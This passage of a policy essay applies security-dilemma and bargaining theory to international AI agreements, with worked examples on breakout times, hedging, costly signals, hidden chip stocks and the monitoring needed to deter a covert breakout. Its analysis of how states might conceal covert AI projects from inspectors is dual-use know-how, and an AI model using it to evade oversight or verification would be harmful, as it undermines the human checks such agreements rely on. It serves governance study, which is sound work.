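Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to take another state's territory or to hold one's own. If defence has a large enough advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies out. Leaders act on their beliefs about which side has the advantage, and those beliefs can be wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attack had the advantage, so each wanted to move first. Jervis writes that if they had known what trenches and machine guns could do, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead.

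The other variable is whether outsiders can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack. A line of forts can't invade anyone. If states can protect themselves with such things, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy something else. Jervis combined the two variables into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
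|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | Dilemma remains, but states may all be able to feel secure |
| Attack and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Computing capacity belongs in the top row, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. Safety research is especially hard to distinguish from a breakout, because a laboratory that studies how a strong model might deceive its users needs strong models, many chips and excellent researchers, as a breakout does.

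Diplomats had a similar argument about weapons in the disarmament talks between the world wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that a blurred line still has clear ground on either side. Some cases are clear for AI too. Jervis counts systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive, and equipment for monitoring data centres is similar. He also observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, which is why many countries ban concealed ones.

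An AI agreement could use that principle by requiring every party to declare its chips. A declared data centre would look the same whatever it was used for, but a state would have little reason to hide one that it used only for permitted purposes. The rule would be imperfect because someone who had smuggled chips past American export controls might hide them just to conceal the smuggling. It would still create a visible difference between compliance and breakout that the chips themselves don't provide.

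Whether AI favours attack or defence is less clear. Under an agreement, attacking means breaking out, and defending means detecting a breakout and responding in time. Attack has the advantage if breakout takes little longer than detection and response, and if a small head start grows quickly, as Gan's model assumes. But nuclear weapons may limit the value of a lead in AI. Jervis argued that a secure ability to retaliate has the same effect as a strong defence, because nobody gains from attacking a state that will destroy them in return.

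That protection depends on the weapons surviving, which AI might threaten. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a scenario in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last of America's next class of missile submarines entered service, detection methods would be decades ahead of what planners had expected. Jervis treated missile submarines as the clearest example of a defensive nuclear weapon, and thought that good methods for finding them would return the advantage to the attacker. Pruet and colleagues do not predict this. None of the senior national security figures they interviewed felt confident predicting how AI would affect security, and they list the balance between offence and defence among the matters that AI developers should help to clarify.

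An agreement that leaves each party about a year from breakout should therefore be treated as doubly dangerous, at least until someone shows that a lead in AI would not be decisive. But the terms of an agreement partly determine whether offence or defence has the advantage. If breakout took much longer than detection and response, defence would have the advantage, even though the purpose of the chips would be just as ambiguous.

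### The spiral and deterrence models

When two states arm against each other, observers tend to explain it in one of two ways. On the spiral model, conflict grows from mutual fear between states that would each accept the status quo. On the deterrence model, it grows when an aggressive state sees weakness in its opponent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout, sets out what follows from each:

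| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | Frightened, with limited aims | Ambitious, and probing for weakness |
| The mistake that leads to war | Punishing a rival in the belief that it will then behave better | Conceding to a rival in the belief that it will then behave better |
| Advice | Conciliate | Stand firm and threaten punishment |
| Result if the rival is the other kind | It demands more, and may ignore a final warning that is real | It becomes more hostile, and minor differences can grow into war |

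People often associate the spiral model with 1914 and the deterrence model with 1939. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, warns that the models fit those cases only roughly, since Hitler would probably have gone to war even if he had judged his opponents correctly. Jervis also points out that supporters of the two models mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants, and that both models can be right about different states. In the 1930s British leaders were so aware of fear's role in causing the First World War that they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

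Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, because he assumed the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders concluded that it must have been implacably hostile all along.

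Worst-case planning treats every rival as the deterrence model does, as a state that only a lack of capacity or fear of the response holds back. The American official Richard Perle gave the usual justification when he said that if the Soviet Union's intentions were in doubt, the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, the arms would be needed, and if it wasn't, the United States would only have wasted money. On the spiral model this leaves out the main cost, which is that the build-up may frighten a peaceful rival into arming. A thoughtful supporter of deterrence does at least ask how the rival will respond to a threat. A worst-case planner has already assumed the answer. (Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects is another deterrence-model policy, and Barnett and Scher think it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects clearly.)

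### One turn of the spiral

Suppose states A and B both comply with an AI agreement and neither intends to cheat. Each estimates the other's breakout time using the invented distribution from earlier, with a median of 12 months and a 22 percent chance of less than 8. Each would need five months to detect a violation and three more to respond by restarting its own development.

State A finds 22 percent too high and hedges. It keeps spare chips installed at permitted sites, holds its best researchers together and rehearses a lawful restart, so it can respond in two months instead of three. These preparations also cut its own breakout time by a third, because they leave the team ready to start unlawfully.

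A now needs 7 months for detection and response, so the chance that an attempt by B would succeed has fallen from 22 percent to 16. B still needs 8 months, but A's median breakout time is now 8 months too, so the chance that an attempt by A would succeed has risen from 22 percent to 50. A now has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking out within 3.3 months, where the figure was previously 5 months. The hedge has lowered the risk to A by 6 percentage points and raised the risk to B by 28. B has correctly estimated what A could do, but it can't observe that A doesn't want to do it.

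B then takes the same precautions. Each state now needs seven months and faces a median of 8, which gives a 40 percent chance that an attempt by the other would succeed:

| Chance that the rival's attempt would beat this state's response | Rival hasn't hedged | Rival has hedged |
|---|---|---|
| This state hasn't hedged | 22% | 50% |
| This state has hedged | 16% | 40% |

Both states have spent resources and are in more danger than when they began. Whether both would hedge depends on how they plan. Suppose that each state sees a 20 percent chance that the other will make an attempt, and that hedging itself is a loss of 1.7 on the earlier scale, where a rival's decisive lead is a loss of 100. If neither hedges, each has an expected loss of 4.4. A state that hedges alone has an expected loss of 4.9, so neither has a reason to go first. But if one state has hedged, the other expects to lose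 10 by doing nothing and 9.7 by hedging too. This is a stag hunt. Each state prefers that nobody hedges, and with these figures it should hedge only if it thinks the other is more than about 62 percent likely to.

If both states plan for the worst and treat an attempt as certain, hedging looks better to each whatever the other does. If the rival hasn't hedged, the expected loss is 22 from doing nothing and 17.7 from hedging. If the rival has hedged, the losses are 50 and 41.7. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma because the planning rule changed, while both states' capabilities and intentions stayed the same. A government that planned on the one-in-twenty case of a 5-month breakout would go further, because even a seven-month response would be too slow.

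These results depend on the assumption that the hedge takes four months off A's breakout time and only one off its response time. If A had instead cut its detection time from five months to four, its own danger would have fallen to the same 16 percent and B's would have stayed at 22 percent. Better detection still carries some risk, because a state that knows exactly where its rival's data centres are also knows where to strike them, but it is a much better choice than preparing to race.

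A longer breakout time also helps. If the median were 24 months at the start, an attempt would have about a 2 percent chance of succeeding, and A's original hedge would raise that chance for B to about 10 percent. B might well accept that risk. The long breakout time in the September 2026 proposal, chosen mainly as a margin for error, would therefore dampen the spiral too.

### Whether a state can prove that it means no harm

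The spiral would stop if A could convince B that A did not want to cheat. A promise won't convince B, because a state that meant to cheat would make the same promise. A costly signal is an action that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can reassure a rival, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

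Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model in which two states interact twice, and the stakes can be smaller in the first round than in the second. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation, 0 from mutual hostility, and −1 from being exploited. A hostile state instead gets 2 from exploiting the other and 1 from mutual cooperation. If the states met only once, a benign state would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to be benign.

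A smaller first round makes cooperation possible with less trust. Let t be the probability that each state initially gives to the other being benign, and let a be the stakes of the first round as a fraction of the second. With these payoffs, and t below one half, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states don't if:

2t < a < 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

If a is too small, a hostile state will cooperate at first so that it can cheat when more is at stake. If a is too large, a benign state won't take the risk. When t is 20 percent, the stakes of the first round must be between 40 and 67 percent of those of the second. When t is 5 percent, they must be between 10 and 11 percent. Kydd emphasises that a suitable first step always exists, but two states that deeply distrust each other have to judge its size very precisely.

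Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato doubt that states can reliably signal good intentions through restraint in practice. They argue that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and so must act on worst-case assumptions. Some offensive realists add that good signals hardly ever exist, because insecure states find restraint too dangerous even when their intentions are benign, and hostile states also behave well when exploitation is difficult. Charles Glaser and others reply that restraint can be the less risky choice. They argue that a state that refuses to cooperate makes a hostile spiral certain with a rival that might have been friendly, while a state that limits its forces, or buys mainly defensive ones, gives the rival a reason to think better of its intentions.

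Yoder and Haynes agree with Kydd that a rational state can't ignore an informative signal and go on assuming the worst. But when they tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, it was only partly supported. Participants identified one another best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts, but they cooperated much less often than it predicts. Low initial trust reduced cooperation considerably, even when the signals should have overcome it. Laboratory volunteers are not heads of government, but there is little reason to think that leaders with far more to lose would be more trusting.

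Offensive realists also have a good point that intentions can change. Jervis, who is much more hopeful about cooperation, accepts that leaders can't bind their successors. Even if B read A's present intentions perfectly, it might still worry about who will govern A in five years, when A will still have the chips and the researchers.

Hidden capacity weakens the signals themselves. Destroying 50,000 chips in front of inspectors is a serious sacrifice for a state that has 100,000, but a small one for a state that also has a million in secret. The observer has to know roughly how many chips the state has before it can infer much from the destruction. Closing a restart team is a better signal in one respect, since a state that planned to cheat would want to keep the team, but its members keep their knowledge and the state could quietly call them back.

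### The two models in the argument over China

*2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a clear recent case for firmness. It argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It holds that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in existing controls, that China's government would use leading AI for repression and military advantage, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. On this view, restraint about chips invites exploitation. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

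Anthropic also describes part of a spiral, warning that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It proposes a lead large enough to remove that fear, but the lead would remove it only for the side that is ahead. Jervis noted that when a state becomes secure by being much stronger than others, it leaves them exposed and likely to arm. Anthropic reports a reaction of this kind. After it gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side set up a Gatling gun.

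Barnett and Scher argue the opposite. For a national project in which the US government races for advanced AI and then tries to control its development worldwide, they rate the risks of war, a permanent authoritarian order and loss of control of the AI as high, and the risk of misuse by smaller groups as low. For an internationally agreed halt, they rate the risks of war and loss of control as low. A government might start the race because it feared that a rival would dominate it, but winning would not protect it from an AI that nobody could control.

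The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they depend heavily on the view that nobody yet knows how to control AI far more capable than people. Someone who agreed with them about what China wants but thought the control problem was nearly solved would rate the race as less dangerous and a rival's victory as relatively worse. The dispute over racing is therefore partly about technology, and evidence about Chinese intentions would not settle it.

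A lead over China may give Beijing a reason to negotiate an agreement. Once the agreement is in place, though, a leader that keeps its best models and its teams has a shorter breakout time. Chinese planners who assumed the worst would then have more reason to hedge than the leader's planners would.

### Evidence that could tell the models apart

A series of threats and counter-threats fits both the spiral model and the deterrence model. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened steadily through the 1930s, but Jervis thinks this mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, because Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up dominating China. So if American and Chinese AI programmes speed up together, that is by itself poor evidence for a spiral.

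The order of events is more informative. On the spiral model, a rival's build-up should follow one's own and slow when one's own slows. On the deterrence model, it should continue regardless, or speed up when one looks weak. Anthropic points out that China launched large programmes to develop its chip industry years before American export controls, so the controls can't have started them. This is some evidence against a simple spiral, but a weak guide to intentions, since many countries support industries they consider important.

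Outsiders can also ask whether a state has more than any defensive purpose requires. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the additional arms were for. The question was a good one, although states tend to underestimate how threatening they look to others. With AI, it would apply best to undeclared capacity, because a large declared data centre has too many innocent explanations.

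Another test is whether the rival accepts limits that would make both sides safer and a breakout harder. A frightened state should want such limits if it trusts the inspectors, while a state planning to cheat should look for exceptions. A refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance, because a state may also refuse inspections to hide a weakness. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout also warns about concessions that increase a rival's power to take more. Giving a rival chips would be such a concession. Openness about one's own data centres adds much less to a rival's power, so it is a safer way to test whether the rival responds to reassurance.

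Jervis recommends policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival were wrong, and hedging through better detection comes close to that. It also avoids provoking the rival into behavior that makes its intentions harder to judge. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B plans to cheat, and then sees B prepare to restart its laboratories. If A had not already hedged in a way that threatened B, perhaps 70 percent of cheats but only 20 percent of honest states would do this, so A should raise its estimate to about 47 percent. If A had, 90 percent of cheats and 80 percent of honest states might do it, and A's estimate should rise only to about 22 percent. A's hedge would have given an honest rival a good reason to behave like a dishonest one, and A would have lost one of its best chances of telling them apart.

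## Hidden capability as a cause of war and of failed agreements

In the hedging example, two states that both meant to comply ended up poorer and in more danger. Each could have foreseen this, and they might have agreed beforehand not to hedge. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon complains that theories of the security dilemma usually skip this possibility. Fighting always wastes something, so two rivals should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to a fight, and anyone who explains a war has to say what prevented such a settlement. One of Fearon's answers is private information, meaning something that one party knows about itself, such as its hidden capacity, that the other cannot observe.

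### The settlement both sides should prefer

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the stake. Both then prefer any settlement that gives A a share between:

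p − c_A and p + c_B

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two states' costs of war, so it always exists if war is costly, the stake is divisible and neither state is risk-seeking. Fearon thinks the stake is usually divisible, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another.

The bargaining range can disappear if the two states disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. But Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would agree about their chances. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid war by sharing what they know and finding the bargaining range, so the puzzle is why they don't.

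### Gambling that the rival is weak

Suppose that the stake is 1 and that fighting costs each side 0.1. One state, the proposer, makes a single demand, which its rival can accept or fight. The rival knows whether it is weak or strong, and the proposer does not:

| | Weak rival | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Value of fighting to the proposer | 0.6 | 0.3 |
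| Value of fighting to the rival | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Largest demand the rival accepts | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The safe demand is 0.5, which either kind of rival accepts. The risky demand is 0.8, which a weak rival accepts and a strong one fights. If w is the probability that the rival is weak, the risky demand is worth 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) to the proposer, which is more than 0.5 when w is above 0.4. When w is 0.5, it is worth 0.55, so the proposer makes the risky demand and fights half the time. If the proposer knew the rival's strength, it would demand 0.8 from a weak rival and 0.5 from a strong one, and there would be no war.

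Uncertainty is harmless in this example when the chance of a weak rival is below 40 percent, because the proposer then plays safe. That threshold is the total cost of fighting divided by the sum of that cost and the gap between the proposer's two chances of winning, here 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3). Halving the gap to 0.15 would raise the threshold to 57 percent. Keeping the original gap but raising the cost of fighting to 0.3 for each side would raise it to 67 percent. In either case, the proposer would play safe even with a 50 percent chance of a weak rival.

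In talks about AI, the two sides might be dividing the computing capacity that an agreement permits, and fighting might mean an unrestrained race or sabotage. A strong rival is one with a covert project or an excellent unreleased model. A proposer who thought its rival was unlikely to have either might demand 80 percent of the capacity. A strong rival would then walk out, although both sides would have done better if the proposer had asked for 40 percent. Governments that fear losing control of AI should consider a race more harmful, which gives them more reason to make the smaller demand that a strong rival would accept. The proposer could make a better offer after a refusal, but a weak rival that expected one would refuse the first offer too.

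### Reasons to hide strength, and weakness

The proposer would learn nothing from a rival's claim to be strong, because a weak rival would make the same claim. A weak rival gets 0.2 if the proposer knows it is weak and 0.5 if the proposer thinks it is strong. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a claim like this, which is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Germans knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it would fight, and their secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

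A strong state may prefer to look weak. Before they went to war in 1904, Russia was confident of beating Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have compromised. But Fearon points out that the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

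A government with an AI advantage has similar reasons to hide it. If it reveals a better training method, its rival can copy it, and if it reveals a hidden data centre, its rival can demand that it close the site or can try to destroy it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even joint safety research can expose sensitive information. A state that seems far behind may also get lighter inspections. But a state that is far behind has an incentive to look strong, which might deter sabotage and win it a larger share of the permitted capacity. Saddam Hussein may similarly have hoped that doubt about his weapons would deter Iran.

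States find it especially hard to convince others that they have no covert project. A state can prove that it has a strong model by letting its rival test the model, but it can't produce anything that proves it has no hidden chips. It would have to open every place where they might be, which would reveal how strong or weak it actually was.

A costly signal can show strength as well as goodwill if a weaker state would be unwilling to send it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances, and notes that convincing signals often bring a real risk of war. Proving strength is therefore more dangerous than proving goodwill. In AI, the quickest way to show strength might be a cyberattack.

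### Hidden projects

In the example, the rival's strength is fixed before the talks begin. Parties to an AI agreement also have to worry about hidden actions, above all a decision to start a covert project after signing. (Power that shifts over time is a separate cause of war, because a state in decline may fight now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if neither side has any secrets.)

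Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analyse hidden decisions to arm. If a state's rivals can see such a decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and there is peace. If they might miss the decision, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present them with the result. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

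This result suggests that the parties to an AI agreement must choose between two risks. If a government waits for proof of cheating, a rival could finish a well-hidden project, but if it acts on suspicion, it will sometimes punish an honest rival. A rival that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has less reason to stay honest.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working towards a nuclear weapon while another watches imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer waits and attacks when it thinks success is near. The project's advances and the observer's discovery of them happen at random times, so the weapon may come as a surprise, or the observer may attack a project that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain how most real cases of this kind went.

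Suspicion can grow without any new evidence. Suppose a covert project must first gather enough chips and then train a model. Each quarter, it has a 30 percent chance of finishing the first stage or, if it has already done so, a 10 percent chance of finishing the second. An observer knows only that the project exists and hasn't succeeded. The probability that it has reached the second stage is 30 percent after one quarter, 79 percent after five and 84 percent after six. A government that had decided to attack once it was 80 percent sure the project was training a model would do so after the sixth quarter, with about a one-in-six chance that the project was still gathering chips.

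If the two figures are swapped, so that gathering chips is the slow stage, the probability is 26 percent after five quarters and 31 percent after ten. It never exceeds a third, because a project that had reached the quick second stage would probably have finished already. How much a long silence should worry an observer therefore depends on which stage is slower. A real AI case would also be harder to judge than this calculation suggests, because a covert laboratory can finish a model and say nothing, whereas a nuclear programme usually reveals its success with a test.

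Bas and Coe also warn that slowing a nuclear programme, or monitoring it better, can encourage a state to seek the bomb. The likely reason is that a rival that expects slow progress, or trusts its monitoring, can wait longer before attacking, which makes seeking the bomb less dangerous. This waiting is much less of a problem under an agreement with prompt punishment for any violation, because the project then gains less time.

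In a later paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that states make these deals either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals are more generous because the state has more to give up, and the threat behind them is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and keep building. A country that is behind in AI could do the same if it expected better terms once it had nearly caught up, so its refusal would not show that it wanted to win the race.

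### Secrecy by choice

States may also create the uncertainty themselves. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study a large class of models in which two states start with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has bought, even though this creates a risk of war.

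The worked example can show why. Suppose the rival starts out weak and can secretly buy strength for 0.15 before the talks. If the proposer were sure the rival would buy it, the proposer would make the safe demand of 0.5. The rival would then get 0.5 whether or not it was strong, so it would have no reason to buy. If the proposer were sure the rival wouldn't buy, the proposer would demand 0.8. The rival would then get 0.2 by staying weak, but 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 by arming and fighting.

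Any predictable choice therefore gives one side a reason to do something else. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, with the rival buying strength 60 percent of the time and the proposer making the risky demand half the time. They then fight 30 percent of the time, although neither had a secret at the start. If the rival had to arm openly, it would arm every time and they would never fight, but it would still end up with 0.35 and the proposer with 0.5. The extra weapons would use up everything gained by avoiding war, so neither side would have a reason to insist on openness.

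Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) argues that ambiguity can leave both sides better off. In its model, a big power faces a small power that can try to acquire advanced weapons. Inspectors could determine with certainty and at very little cost whether it has them, but the small power may refuse to let the inspectors in. The big power might be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

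If inspections always take place, an unarmed small power is exposed to attack by the opportunist, so it has a strong reason to arm. If they never do, the opportunist's doubt gives it some protection whether or not it has armed, and it has less reason to pay for weapons. Some temptation to arm remains, because an opportunist who was sure that the small power was unarmed would attack. Baliga and Sjöström find that a tough message from the big power, in effect a demand for inspections, always raises the risk that the small power will arm.

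Baliga and Sjöström assume a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. Revealing a weapon could then convince the big power that it faces such a leader, and provoke the attack that the weapon was meant to deter. Without this assumption, a small power that had weapons might be expected to show them, so refusing an inspection would amount to admitting weakness. A state that had built a covert AI model would also have reason to keep quiet, because revealing the model would prove that it had broken the agreement.

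The case for ambiguity has limits. If weapons are so expensive that the small power wouldn't buy them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing by tolerating doubt. Ambiguity can also lead an opportunist to attack a small power that turns out to be armed. And the United States and China are both big powers with nuclear weapons, so neither needs doubts about its AI to deter an invasion. The model fits their case better if "attack" means that the stronger party abandons the agreement when it learns how far behind the other is. The weaker party would then have a reason to build up quietly before inspectors arrived.

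### When AI rivals know more about each other

Researchers who model AI races have asked whether rivals who know more about each other's capabilities take more or fewer risks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) in which teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. In different versions of the model, each team knows no one's capability, only its own, or everyone's.

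Suppose there are two teams, and each thinks that losing is as bad as a disaster. Solving the model for this case gives the following chances of disaster:

| Capabilities vary | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| From 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When both teams know everything, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The other team could then overtake it only by abandoning safety entirely, which would make disaster certain. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, so the leader's safety averages a third, which gives the 67 percent chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing each choose a safety of 0.5.

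In this model, more information makes disaster more likely on average, but its effect in any one case depends on what the teams learn. In the first row, information lowers the danger if it reveals a gap of more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and raises the danger if it reveals a closer race.

The result also depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) solve for safety choices under different information about national capabilities, and according to Gan their central question is how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. In the example, suppose instead that a higher score only improves the odds, with each 0.1 of advantage adding 7.5 percentage points to an even chance of winning. One team has a capability 0.6 higher than the other's. If neither knows which team is ahead, both choose a safety of 0.67 and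 the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If both know, the leader raises its safety to 0.87 and the follower cuts its own to 0.47. Information makes this race safer because the more careful team wins 65 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of disaster to 27 percent.

People in experiments also take risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved them forward faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind chose it more often. The setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people would act if their choices endangered everyone.

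Uncertainty about the technology can also restrain a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a model in which governments either pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments knew exactly what capability superintelligence required, the frontrunner might race because it would be sure of winning, but without that knowledge neither side can be sure.

These models support keeping rivals ignorant only while a race is under way. Once an agreement has stopped the race, the parties no longer trade safety for speed, so the main reason information raises the danger is gone. If the agreement collapsed, though, each side would start the race with what it had learned from inspections, and that knowledge would be most dangerous if the two were closely matched.

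### Time, chance and talking

Private information explains a short crisis better than a long rivalry. States that have watched each other for decades should have learned a great deal, so a ten-year-old secret shouldn't still be preventing an agreement. But AI rivals keep acquiring new secrets, because their chip stocks grow every year and they keep building unreleased models that the other side can't test. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

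Some conflict, however, may have causes other than hidden information. Gan cites a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) in which states fight even though they know everything about each other, because an advantage won today also brings future benefits. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the run-up to superintelligence and gives more weight to the difficulty of committing to a bargain than to private information. On that view, perfect intelligence about a rival would remove only part of the danger.

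Private information also doesn't predict which crises will end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the worked example, the proposer always makes the same demand at even odds, and whether war follows depends on which kind of rival it happens to face. A historian who compared a crisis that ended in war with one that didn't might find no difference in how the proposer behaved.

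The objection that talks should reveal the truth is sometimes right. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two players who each probably want weapons only if the other is likely to get them, though there is a small chance that either wants them regardless. An arms race can be certain without talks, even though nearly all such players would prefer to avoid it, but talks can reduce its probability almost to zero if players who always want weapons are rare enough. The stag hunt over hedging looks much like this, and Fearon also thinks a small number of states should be able to solve it by talking.

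Talks help when both sides want restraint, because neither gains by misleading the other. They help less when states are dividing a fixed stake, because a weak state gains by seeming strong. Negotiators on an AI agreement would face both problems at once. They could probably make progress by discussing hedges that neither side wants, such as teams kept ready to restart. Asking each other about hidden chips would probably help much less while they are also arguing over how many each side may keep.

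Inspections provide evidence that is harder to fake than a statement, but models differ on whether inspections bring peace. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when rivals can see a decision to arm, while Baliga and Sjöström find that inspections can encourage arming. The results probably differ because the observers see different things. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors report whether the small power has weapons, which exposes it if it has none. In Debs and Monteiro's, the observer sees the decision to arm, so it can threaten to punish that decision and leave alone a state that doesn't arm. For AI, inspections would be safer if they detected new construction and forbidden training runs without measuring how good each side's best model is.

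## Can uncertainty alone make an AI agreement unstable?

Two states that both mean to keep an AI agreement could still lose it because each is uncertain about the other, according to this argument:

1. Neither state is cheating or plans to.
2. Each state can only estimate the other's breakout time, and the estimate is a wide range.
3. Each state plans on the short end of that range.
4. No monitoring that both states would pay for could deter a breakout that fast.
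5. So each state leaves the agreement, or hedges against the other.

The width of the ranges is hard to dispute because outsiders can establish so little about a rival's chips and know-how. The other steps in the argument are less secure. The claim about monitoring is the easiest to test, because Gan's model of an agreed pause measures the cost of monitoring and the gains from cooperation on the same scale.

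### What monitoring must achieve and what it can cost

In the model, a leading country and a following country have both paused. At a public review of the agreement, each chooses whether to go on pausing or to advance in secret. The payoffs are the same for both:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These numbers come from assuming that survival is worth 1 to a country and advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that breaks out gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing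 whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0.

Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. If the response window is w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that catches its rival restarts its own programme, and both then get 1.0. Someone thinking of cheating therefore faces a gamble that pays 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if somebody does. Complying is at least as good as the gamble if:

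e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w. The 0.383 is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), which Gan calls the breakout temptation. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed, because inspectors have half as many chances to detect cheating.

There is also a ceiling on monitoring. Each country pays 27 times m for it, and will accept that only if cooperation still beats racing. The gain from cooperation is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so m can't be more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter than that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, and the countries turn it down. (Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the follower's window shrinks, and it falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.)

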